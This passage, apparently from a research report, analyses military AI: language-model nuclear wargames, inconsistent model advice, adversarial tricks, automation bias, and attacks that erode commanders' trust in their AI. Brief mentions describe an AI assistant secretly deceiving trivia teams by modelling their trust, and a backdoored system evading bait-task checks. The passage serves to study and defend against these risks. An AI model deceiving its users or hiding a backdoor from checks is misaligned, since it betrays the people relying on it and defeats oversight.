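*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study of how such models behave against each other. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.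 The 21 games included one for each model against itself, and 12 of the games had a deadline set by the scenario.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. In deadline games, it was restrained until near the end, when it escalated sharply.

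The models forecast one another fairly well in open-ended games, with average errors of 85 to 149 points on the same scale, but their forecasts failed at decisive moments in games with a deadline. In one of these, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn and forecast that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

Some tendencies were consistent throughout. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents had a record of this but did not adjust. A stable pattern is therefore useful only to an opponent who notices it and acts on it.

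The number of games is small. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins fell in its eight deadline games. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have caused the change instead. Payne considers this unlikely because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. He also notes that the models' styles resembled those in an earlier study he co-wrote, which covered nearly 32,000 choices in a much simpler game. Google's model was ruthless there too, and OpenAI's models were cooperative. That study used an earlier generation of models, so some tendencies may persist from one generation to the next.

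Drinkall also found large differences between models. In 90 simulated conflicts, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. A rival who knew which model an army used would learn something about the model's average behaviour, though much less about any single decision.

Studies of individual answers give a less stable picture. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, described a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan to five models and asked each for advice to the US president. They collected 20 answers at a time and measured

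inconsistency = the average of 1 − *B*(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*) over all 190 pairs of answers,

where *B* is a score from another language model for how similar two texts are in meaning. Identical texts have an inconsistency of 0. In trials on ordinary questions, replacing words with synonyms gave 0.08, reordering a text gave 0.17 and changing its meaning gave 0.37. The team treated 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning, and all five models gave inconsistent answers by this standard.

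Part of the variation came from randomness that developers deliberately build into the choice of each word. But with that randomness switched off, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than the randomness had. The five models are now old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results for newer ones. A 2024 experiment found sudden escalation that was hard to predict, and a 2025 study found much the same in 12 more recent models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests how reliable a model's choices are by repeating each question, shuffling the order of the answers and adding framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios.

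The two sets of findings are compatible because two plans can differ in most details and still both recommend guarding the north. That location may be all an attacker needs to know.

### What a rival without access could use

A rival without access to an AI system usually doesn't know which version of a model the system runs on, what instructions and data it receives, or whether the commander will take its advice. In the guarding game, suppose the rival forecasts the system's advice correctly 70% of the time and the commander follows that advice 80% of the time. The rival then correctly predicts where the force will be in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases, and the defender holds 43% of the time instead of 38%. If the commander follows the advice only half the time, the forecast is worthless.

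If the system uses a public model, the rival can run that model thousands of times with guesses about the instructions and the situation. This might well reveal broad tendencies, such as a reluctance to recommend concessions, but it seems much less likely to reveal which of two valleys the system will recommend that a brigade defend on a given day. Nobody has published a test of whether such simulations predict a military system's advice better than an analyst who knows the enemy's doctrine and commanders.

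A rival may also be able to change the advice by changing the situation, for example by issuing an ultimatum that imposes a deadline. If deadlines did cause the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour, a rival could trigger that change on purpose, or by accident if it had tested the model only in open-ended crises.

### Whether absurd actions break an opponent's AI

The Forge's essay on Australian strategy proposes "Inverse Logic" as a companion to its data desert. Australian forces would confront an enemy's AI with bizarre actions, such as flying drones as if they were flocks of birds, faking fleet movements and deploying decoys that fit no category. The essay predicts, without citing any test, that this would collapse the AI's probability estimates and exhaust its computing power, forcing the enemy to return to human decision-making.

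Wang and colleagues tried several simple, strange strategies against the Go-playing AI KataGo, including random moves, random moves near the edge, a spiral, and a mirror image of KataGo's own moves. The edge strategy did best, winning 45% of games when KataGo played black without search. None of the strategies worked well once KataGo searched even four positions per move. When a rule kept KataGo from passing too soon, none worked well even without search, so most of the earlier wins probably came from premature passes.

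A much weaker version of KataGo, from about a quarter of the way through its training, lost every game to the random and edge strategies when it played without search. Absurd actions can therefore beat a poorly trained system that doesn't look ahead. The adversary that captured rings also played moves that look absurd to a Go player, but its training had selected them because KataGo handled them badly.

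Targeting also matters in simplified versions of poker. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removed some of a program's options during play. Removing options chosen by a trained adversary was 2.2 times as effective as removing random ones in a small game, and 4.8 times as effective in a larger one. Removing options is different from surprising an opponent, but in both experiments random disruption did far less than disruption aimed at a particular program.

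The claim that unlikely events make probability estimates collapse is wrong as a general rule. Suppose a system puts the odds of an attack in the north, as opposed to the south, at 1 to 2. It then detects a strange fleet movement and updates the odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the movement before a northern attack ÷ probability of the movement before a southern attack).

The odds depend on how much likelier the movement is before one attack than before the other. A truly random movement is equally likely before both, so even if its chance of occurring is one in a million, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change.

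An unfamiliar input is one unlike anything in the training data, and it need not be random. It can cause serious errors because the system has no good basis for its probabilities. If the system wrongly gives the input a one-in-a-million chance of appearing before a northern attack and a one-in-a-billion chance before a southern one, the ratio is 1,000 and the odds of a northern attack jump to 500 to 1. That would be disastrous for a defender about to be attacked in the south. But the error could just as easily have favored the south, and an attacker who doesn't know the system can't predict which error the input will cause.

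Strange inputs need not use up the enemy's computing power either, since planning software can limit its search, as KataGo does.

A well-designed system could also flag unfamiliar inputs for staff to check. If it receives 10,000 reports a day and flags 1% of them, the staff have 100 to check. If an enemy adds 400 absurd reports and the system flags them all, the staff have 500. Decoys create the same kind of extra work, and a cluster of flagged reports also shows the staff where the enemy is active. As with decoys, retraining would weaken any trick that the enemy repeats, so the enemy would have to keep changing its absurd actions.

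Acting at random also has disadvantages for the attacker. In the guarding game, the attacker's best strategy is to attack the north a third of the time, which limits the defender's chance of holding to 0.5. If the attacker tosses a coin instead, the defender can guard the north and hold with probability 0.6. Ships sent on a pointless course cannot be used for anything else. The essay also warns that a confused AI may recommend aggressive action.

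Varying routes, timings and formations is still sensible because it gives forecasting software fewer patterns to learn. Being hard to predict is a more modest aim than breaking the enemy's AI, and armies pursued it long before AI.

### Predictable to its owner but not to its enemy

The people responsible for a military AI system need to know what it will do. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, makes this point and distinguishes predictability (what a system will do) from understandability (why it does it). *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo et al., 2022) calls the difficulty of forecasting an AI system's outputs the "predictability problem".

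A commander has to coordinate other units with whatever the system proposes, and a lawyer has to judge the likely harm of a strike before it happens. Testers have to predict from a limited number of trials how the system will behave in service, which is hard if its behaviour changes with the circumstances. In Drinkall's simulations, the average civilian-harm score of the models' chosen actions rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test would have made the models look safer than they were. Testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would also have been misleading.

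This is compatible with the guarding game, where the best strategy is random, because the owner and the enemy don't have to know the same things. Suppose planning software picks north or south with equal probability and shows the result only to the commander. The commander knows where the force will be and can plan around it. Even an enemy who knows the full rule doesn't know the result, so the defender still holds half the time. Lawyers can review both options beforehand. If the software records the secret number that started its random generator, testers can later reproduce every choice.

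Random choice should apply only to options that are lawful and about equally good. Estimates and limits should be consistent, because there is no benefit in randomly classifying a launcher as a truck or randomly lifting a legal limit. This consistency does, however, let an opponent reuse a perception error once it has found one.

A system's recommendations are also hard to predict if the enemy can't see its data, even when the software always gives the same answer to the same data. Secrecy offers less protection when much of the data consists of observations of the enemy, because the enemy then knows part of the input and can change it.

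The inconsistency that Shrivastava and colleagues measured can't replace deliberate random choice, because the owner can't anticipate it either and it doesn't follow the probabilities that would make the system hard to exploit. If small changes in wording alter the advice, an enemy whose messages or news reports enter the model's input might gain some influence over that advice, though nobody has shown this in a military system.

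A commander can also undo the benefit of a random choice. Suppose the software picks the north and the south equally often, but the commander thinks the north matters more and overrules half the instructions to guard the south. The force then guards the north 75% of the time. An enemy who notices will attack the south, and the defender's chance of holding drops from 50% to 40%.

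## Over-reliance: how wrong outputs pass a human check

Armed forces keep people in the decision chain mainly to stop bad recommendations, although a commander who overrules the software can also reject a good one. Suppose 10% of a system's outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. The wrong outputs they approve then make up 4% of all outputs. If haste cuts the catch rate to 20%, that share rises to 8%.

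Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a decoy. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a classifier misses a launcher.

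People can also reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgment, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Calibrated trust avoids both this and over-reliance, but it takes more than relying on a system as often as it is right. Suppose 10 of every 100 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 10 at random relies on the system as often as it is right, but on average catches only one error and throws out nine correct outputs.

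Trust in one of a system's abilities doesn't justify trust in another. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) separates a system's capability and reliability from its moral qualities. A targeting system can be very good at finding vehicles without accounting for the civilians next to them.

### Why people catch a deception less often than a fault

To catch an error, a reviewer has to examine the output properly and then recognise that it is wrong. So

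share of outputs that are wrong and get through = *e*(1 − *as*),

where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *a* is the probability that the reviewer examines an output properly, and *s* is the probability that a reviewer who does so recognises an error. If *e* is 10%, *a* is 75% and *s* is 80%, reviewers catch 60% of the errors and 4% of outputs get through wrong. Haste mainly lowers *a*. If it falls to 25%, the figure rises to 8%.

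A deliberate deception mainly lowers *s*. Many random faults are obvious, such as a "launcher" in the middle of a lake, because nothing selects them for plausibility. But an opponent can choose plausible decoys. If it builds ten designs and its own officers recognise eight as fakes, it can field the other two. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that operators more readily accept outputs that fit their expectations, so the opponent can also put the decoys where the enemy expects launchers. Suppose this halves *s* to 40%.

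| Wrong outputs that get through | Careful review | Hasty review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random faults | 4% | 8% |
| Deceptions chosen to look plausible | 7% | 9% |

These numbers are invented, and no published test seems to compare how often military reviewers catch deceptions with how often they catch random faults. The catch rate would depend heavily on what the reviewer sees. A good decoy may fool both the reviewer and the classifier, but a computed pattern on an ordinary truck should be easy to catch if the reviewer opens the image instead of approving an icon on a map.

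### Experiments with civilians and cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each participant had ten rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds in each to identify a partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds, participants then saw an answer attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could switch to it.

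The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. People also switched more in harder rounds and less if they had done well in practice. But switching was often right, because the advice was often correct and participants had got only 53% of the practice rounds right. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who is open to advice than of who follows bad advice.

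In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested the effect of bad advice directly. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to find the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. The estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

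The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the civilians' rate hardly differed between the two.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the result, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the civilians, and made only 20 of these errors. They also got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and the statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage. They were students, and the test involved no real targets or fatigue.

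Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference in two experiments, with 135 and 423 civilian participants. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer and had to decide whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

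When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41%, worse than guessing, in the second. The robot had told them it could be wrong. A plain machine that only displayed text changed people's answers almost as often as a talking humanoid did.

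The most likely reason for the gap between the two studies is that Holbrook's participants had no way to check, while the cadets could see the evidence in their easier rounds. Holbrook's participants couldn't look at the marked image again, and nobody told them whether the robot had been right in earlier rounds. In the first experiment, those who gave in had been 49% confident in their original answer, compared with 66% for those who held firm.

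An analyst who compares an alert with a sharp satellite image is more like the cadets. An analyst who receives a summary of intercepts they can't read is closer to Holbrook's participants. The percentages don't carry over to a military staff. Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real targeting, and they call for tests with trained people.

### Experiments with trained people

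*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which experience reduced radiologists' over-reliance on AI but did not prevent it. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among the very experienced. An opponent could exploit the same effect by waiting to interfere with a targeting system until its users relied on it.

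Two experiments much closer to real targeting found the opposite tendency. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision support system used in military targeting and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

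This is the best evidence that soldiers don't simply defer to a machine. But comparing AI with human advisers doesn't show how many wrong recommendations the soldiers would stop. If they approved 70% of bad strikes proposed by an officer and 60% of the same strikes proposed by software, they would be averse to the software but still let most of its errors through. An experiment also can't reproduce months of routine approvals.

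Accounts differ on how Israel used the Lavender system in Gaza. A passage from the article, quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, cites reports that operators approved the system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong, and attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, the leniency was in the rules of engagement, and testing individual operators wouldn't detect it.

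### Rejecting good advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms forecast better than people do. An adversary might try to provoke this reaction, known as algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged recommendations taken from Dutch government reports on cyber threats, and tended to disagree with those labelled as coming from AI. Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none of them mentioned following its advice blindly. Their accounts are weak evidence about behaviour, because people may not notice when advice has swayed them.

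Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, which is about how many easier rounds with AI advice they had in total, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then be counted as rejecting the AI's advice.

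A review that rejects many outputs isn't necessarily effective. Suppose a system identifies 100 targets and ten are wrong. If reviewers reject six of the wrong ones but also half of the 90 correct ones, they approve 45 real targets and 4 wrong ones. About 8% of what they approve is wrong, compared with 10% without a review, and they have lost half of the real targets.

### How doctrine and training shaped Patriot and Aegis

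The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that track aircraft and missiles and can fire with or without human approval. They are older than today's machine learning, but their crews also had to decide when to trust a machine's output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare them because the Army and Navy ran very similar systems in different ways.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified target. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that human and machine failures had combined, and it faulted Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Army guidance had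 made automatic engagement the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Crews trained largely through rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them another reason to trust it.

The Navy expected its crews to question Aegis. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, and advised sending aircraft to look at any contact that did not reply. But if time was short, the crew had to assume the contact was an enemy.

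Scepticism about the machine has its own risks. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people, a disaster the crew would have prevented by believing the ship's Aegis combat system. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, which was fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack, reported a descending military aircraft.

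These accidents are too few to show which approach is safer, particularly since Patriot crews had to be ready for ballistic missiles. But the Patriot crews chose neither the default mode nor their training, which shows that an organisation can build over-reliance into its procedures. An opponent who knows the default mode also has some idea of how much checking to expect from the crew.

### Haste, volume and persuasive explanations

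In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed a facial recognition system's decisions more often when they had the least time. This improved their results, because the system was usually right. Their accuracy fell when it was wrong, but time pressure didn't significantly increase how many of its errors they accepted, perhaps because the experiment included so few errors. Even with the system's help, people did worse than the system alone. Relying more on a machine under time pressure can therefore be sensible when it is usually right, but becomes harmful if an adversary has raised its error rate.

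Fatigue may add to the problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that pointed out possible undersea threats. Tired participants relied on it no more than rested ones did, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

The more targets an AI system produces, the less time people have to check each one. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, more than 180 times as many. At the US Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, 20 people dividing the work would each have 72 seconds per decision. In that time, a person could look at an image but could hardly find a second source.

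The order of a list also influences what people examine. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled a computer's list of possible fingerprint matches before giving it to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print the computer had supposedly ranked most similar. A ranked target list could have the same effect.

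Software may filter out some options before a commander sees them. A reviewer who carefully checks each proposed target still can't notice a better one that the software has removed. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026), a US defence publication, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but gives the recommendation too much weight. The essay blames institutions that value speed and apparent certainty over deliberation.

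Language models can also make a wrong recommendation sound convincing. The review of clinical reasoning describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias, even when the model was wrong. This result is consistent with the concern, but doesn't separate the effect of fluent writing from the effect of advice in general.

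Explanations can help if they point to evidence the reviewer can inspect. In the Israeli experiments, explanatory information reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But greater acceptance is an improvement only when the recommendation is right. A photograph of a good decoy, offered as evidence, may make the false target more believable to the reviewer.

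### When the reviewer loses the skill to check

People may check outputs less carefully when a system is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose developers reduce a system's error rate from 10% to 2%, and reviewers become less careful and catch 20% of errors instead of 60%. The share of outputs that are wrong and pass review still falls, from 4% to 1.6%. But if an adversary then causes errors in another 10% of outputs, that share is higher with the improved system, at 9.6% (12% × 0.8), than with the old one, at 8% (20% × 0.4).

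Reviewers who only approve a machine's work also get little practice at doing it themselves. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that their attention fades first, then their skills, until they are supervising in name only. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a possible example. Ice on the aircraft led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report concerns that automation had left pilots with too few chances to practise, but a flood of confusing alerts also contributed, so it is unclear how much lost skill mattered.

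An image analyst who learns to recognise launchers from images that a classifier has already marked may also learn the classifier's mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type, and then classified more samples without it. Earlier work had found that people kept making the AI's error after they stopped using it. In these experiments, warning people that the AI could be wrong reduced the effect.

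If the same thing happens in targeting, a reviewer who has learned from the classifier to read a certain decoy as a launcher will confirm the next one as a launcher too. No public study has measured this among military analysts. Many current analysts learned to read images before Maven, so any loss of skill may not become obvious until they retire.

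## Making an adversary doubt its own AI

An army whose analysts can no longer work without a classifier would suffer badly if its commanders stopped trusting the classifier. An adversary may therefore try to make the army's staff reject outputs that are mostly right, rather than accept false ones.

### When a corrupted system is still worth using

Suppose a commander working alone decides correctly in 70% of cases, and an AI system is right in 90%. An adversary corrupts 5% of cases so that the AI always gets them wrong. The AI is still right in 90% of the other 95%, or 85.5% of all cases, so the corruption lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. If the commander reacts by switching the system off, accuracy drops from the original 90% to 70%. That loss of 20 points is more than four times the loss from the corruption alone.

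If the adversary corrupts a fraction *c* of cases, the AI's accuracy is 0.9 × (1 − *c*). A rational commander should keep using the system as long as this is above 0.7, which requires *c* to be below 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 22%.

The 22% figure depends on all errors being equally harmful and on the commander being unable to recognise the corrupted cases. If 5% of cases were corrupted, a commander who could recognise them would use their own judgment in those cases and be right in 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89% of all cases, only one point lower than without the corruption. The figure also depends on the attack not affecting the commander's own accuracy, though a good decoy can fool people too. If years of relying on the system have already lowered that accuracy to 60%, abandoning the system means a drop of 30 points, and it is worth keeping until the adversary has corrupted a third of cases.

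### When withdrawal is reasonable

Some errors in war do more harm than others, and an adversary who can choose which cases to corrupt will aim for the most harmful errors, such as the system labeling a friendly unit as hostile. In 100 cases, the commander alone makes 30 ordinary errors. The AI makes 9.5 ordinary errors plus the 5 that the adversary causes. If each of those 5 does more than 4.1 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the commander does better alone. A single catastrophic error can therefore justify no longer relying on the AI, if it gives good reason to expect more like it.

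When staff find one planted error, the commander also doesn't know how many others there are, if any. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the adversary has corrupted 5% of cases and a 20% chance that it has corrupted 60%. If the commander has to choose permanently between keeping and abandoning the system, keeping it is still better, and would be until the chance of the heavier corruption exceeded about 31%. But the commander can also switch the system off for three days of a 30-day campaign, find out how much is corrupted, and then decide.

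| Policy over 30 days | Accuracy if 5% corrupted | Accuracy if 60% corrupted | Expected accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep using the system | 85.5% | 36% | 75.6% |
| Abandon it | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Pause for three days, then decide | 84% | 70% | 81.2% |

The pause is best because it sacrifices little and avoids the worst outcome, but it works only if three days are enough to measure the corruption. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulated a surveillance team that planted "bait tasks" with known answers to reveal which of its members an attacker had compromised. In the example here, 20 such tasks would usually be enough to tell light corruption from heavy, since the system would get about 17 right if lightly corrupted and 7 if heavily corrupted. But a system with a backdoor would pass this test unless the bait happened to contain the trigger.

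### Experiments on reducing reliance

There is little evidence on whether people abandon attacked systems too soon. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, went through a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people who use the systems.

The most direct experiment is in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023). Lu, Li and colleagues asked 225 online workers in the United States to identify birds in photographs, choosing from nine kinds. For each photograph, the worker made a guess, saw an AI model's answer, and then gave a final answer. The model was normally right 96% of the time, but the team altered 5 of the first 16 photographs to make it fail. For some workers, the team picked those five at random. For others, it picked the ones people were likely to feel surest about, based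 on how much 179 people in an earlier trial had agreed with one another. Everyone then saw ten unaltered photographs, all of which the model identified correctly.

On those last ten, workers who had seen the model fail on easy birds gave the same final answer as the model less often than workers who had seen it fail at random. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the choice of photographs didn't matter. That choice explained only about 2% of the variation between workers. Workers who had seen the model fail on easy birds also reported less trust in it, but the evidence for this was weaker (*p* = 0.07). The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. It also made no clear difference whether the model's wrong answer was a random bird or the one least like the bird in the picture.

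In an easy case, people can check the adviser's answer against what they already know. This suggests that a targeting system could lose more trust by mislabeling a sharp image of an ordinary truck than by missing a launcher that no analyst could have seen either.

The experiment doesn't show how much the attacks reduced reliance overall, because every worker saw some attacked photographs. The team also attacked 31% of the first photographs, well above the 22% limit in the commander's example, so some of the drop in reliance may have been a sensible response to a model that had become unreliable.

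Lu and colleagues also designed software that decides when to attack. Like *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023), it treats trust as a hidden state that can be estimated from the advice people accept. The software weighs the likely drop in reliance against the downsides of an attack, including the risk of exposure. When those downsides were moderate, it beat simpler strategies such as attacking every time or only on easy cases. But it was tested only on simulated users, and the attacker scored points whenever a user rejected the AI's advice, even if the attacker had made that advice wrong. Rejecting wrong advice is good for the user, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions.

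A later experiment, *Learning to Lie*, used a model of trust to mislead people instead of driving them away. An AI assistant secretly worked against three-person teams answering trivia questions. It learned how their trust changed over time and used this to harm their decisions.

### Attacks that work only while people trust the system

Fan and colleagues model how the two aims interfere with each other. In their model, a corrupted output changes a decision only if the person is relying on the AI at that moment. The person relies on it while a trust score is above some threshold, and after each output

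new trust = *α* × old trust + (1 − *α*) × rating of the latest output,

where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly opinions change. Once trust falls below the threshold, people decide for themselves and further attacks achieve nothing. In a simulation of ten decisions, two attacks did the most damage. The best timing was one at the start and one at the end, which gave the AI time to regain trust in between.

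That simulation assumed that people were right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, so losing trust improved their decisions. In the commander's example, the AI is the better of the two, which changes the best timing. Suppose the attacker can attack only one of *n* decisions. The average error rate is

[*e*ₐ + (*n* − 1)*e*ₕ]/*n* for an attack on the first decision, and [*e*ₐ + (*n* − 1)*e*ₘ]/*n* for an attack on the last,

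where *e*ₐ is the error rate under attack, *e*ₕ is the person's own error rate and *e*ₘ is the AI's. With ten decisions, a certain error under attack, and the commander's and AI's error rates of 30% and 10%, the early attack produces errors in 37% of decisions and the late one in 19%. The early attack does more damage because the person notices it and goes back to their own weaker judgment.

This result depends heavily on whether the commander regains trust in the AI. The formula for one early attack assumes this never happens, but Fan and colleagues' analysis of two separate attacks assumes it does. If the commander started relying on the AI again after three decisions, the early attack would cause errors in 25% of decisions.

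### How confidence decays and recovers

Research on alarms distinguishes between acting when an alarm sounds and feeling safe when it is silent. False alarms mainly make people less likely to act, though they can also make people feel less safe when the alarm is silent. Missed dangers mainly have the second effect. An adversary could therefore use decoys to trigger false alarms and make staff ignore alerts. Decoys may also spread doubt faster than concealment does, because staff tend to discover false alarms sooner than misses.

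Fan and colleagues' review of earlier research finds that bad experiences affect trust more than good ones, though a run of successes can rebuild it. People who have stopped looking at a system's answers won't see those successes. Lu and colleagues' workers kept seeing the model's answers, yet the difference in reliance still showed up across ten photographs on which the model made no mistakes. The experiment was too short to show how long the difference would have lasted.

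*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a way to correct both too much and too little trust in an AI. Showing people reasons for the AI's answer when their trust was low, and reasons against it when their trust was high, cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Slowing the interaction down reduced over-reliance but did not help people who trusted the AI too little. More time alone may therefore not restore a military staff's confidence in its AI.

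### Stuxnet and the operators at Natanz

Stuxnet, the best-known sabotage that made people doubt their own equipment, did not involve AI. It was malicious software that the United States and Israel used against the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructed the attack from the software's code and from photographs and film of the plant. An early version, submitted to a virus-scanning website in 2007, took over the controllers that protected the centrifuges in order to raise the gas pressure inside them. A later, simpler version changed the speed of their rotors. *More Stuxnet News* (Schneier, 2011) describes how the software recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators while the centrifuges tore themselves apart.

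Iran was an easy target for this kind of deception because its centrifuges had an obsolete design that it had never run reliably, so its operators were used to seeing failed machines on their screens. The attackers wanted Iran to blame its own design, according to the Iran Times's summary of reporting by David Sanger of The New York Times. Langner thought the attackers could have caused catastrophic destruction but held back, which preserved their cover, according to Threatpost.

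Sanger said in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that the Iranians fired people and took centrifuges offline while they looked for the cause. One official told him that the aim was "to make them feel stupid". The US officially estimated that the attack delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but some outside experts thought Iran recovered fairly quickly. Langner warns that the problems inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had a completely different cause.

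Stuxnet exploited trust as well as doubt, since the operators would blame the centrifuges only if they believed the readings on their screens. A similar attack on a military classifier would cause errors like those the classifier was already known to make, such as missing vehicles in snow. Its owner might then spend weeks retraining the model without looking for an intruder. There is no public record of such an attack.

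### Plans and forecasts that nobody can check

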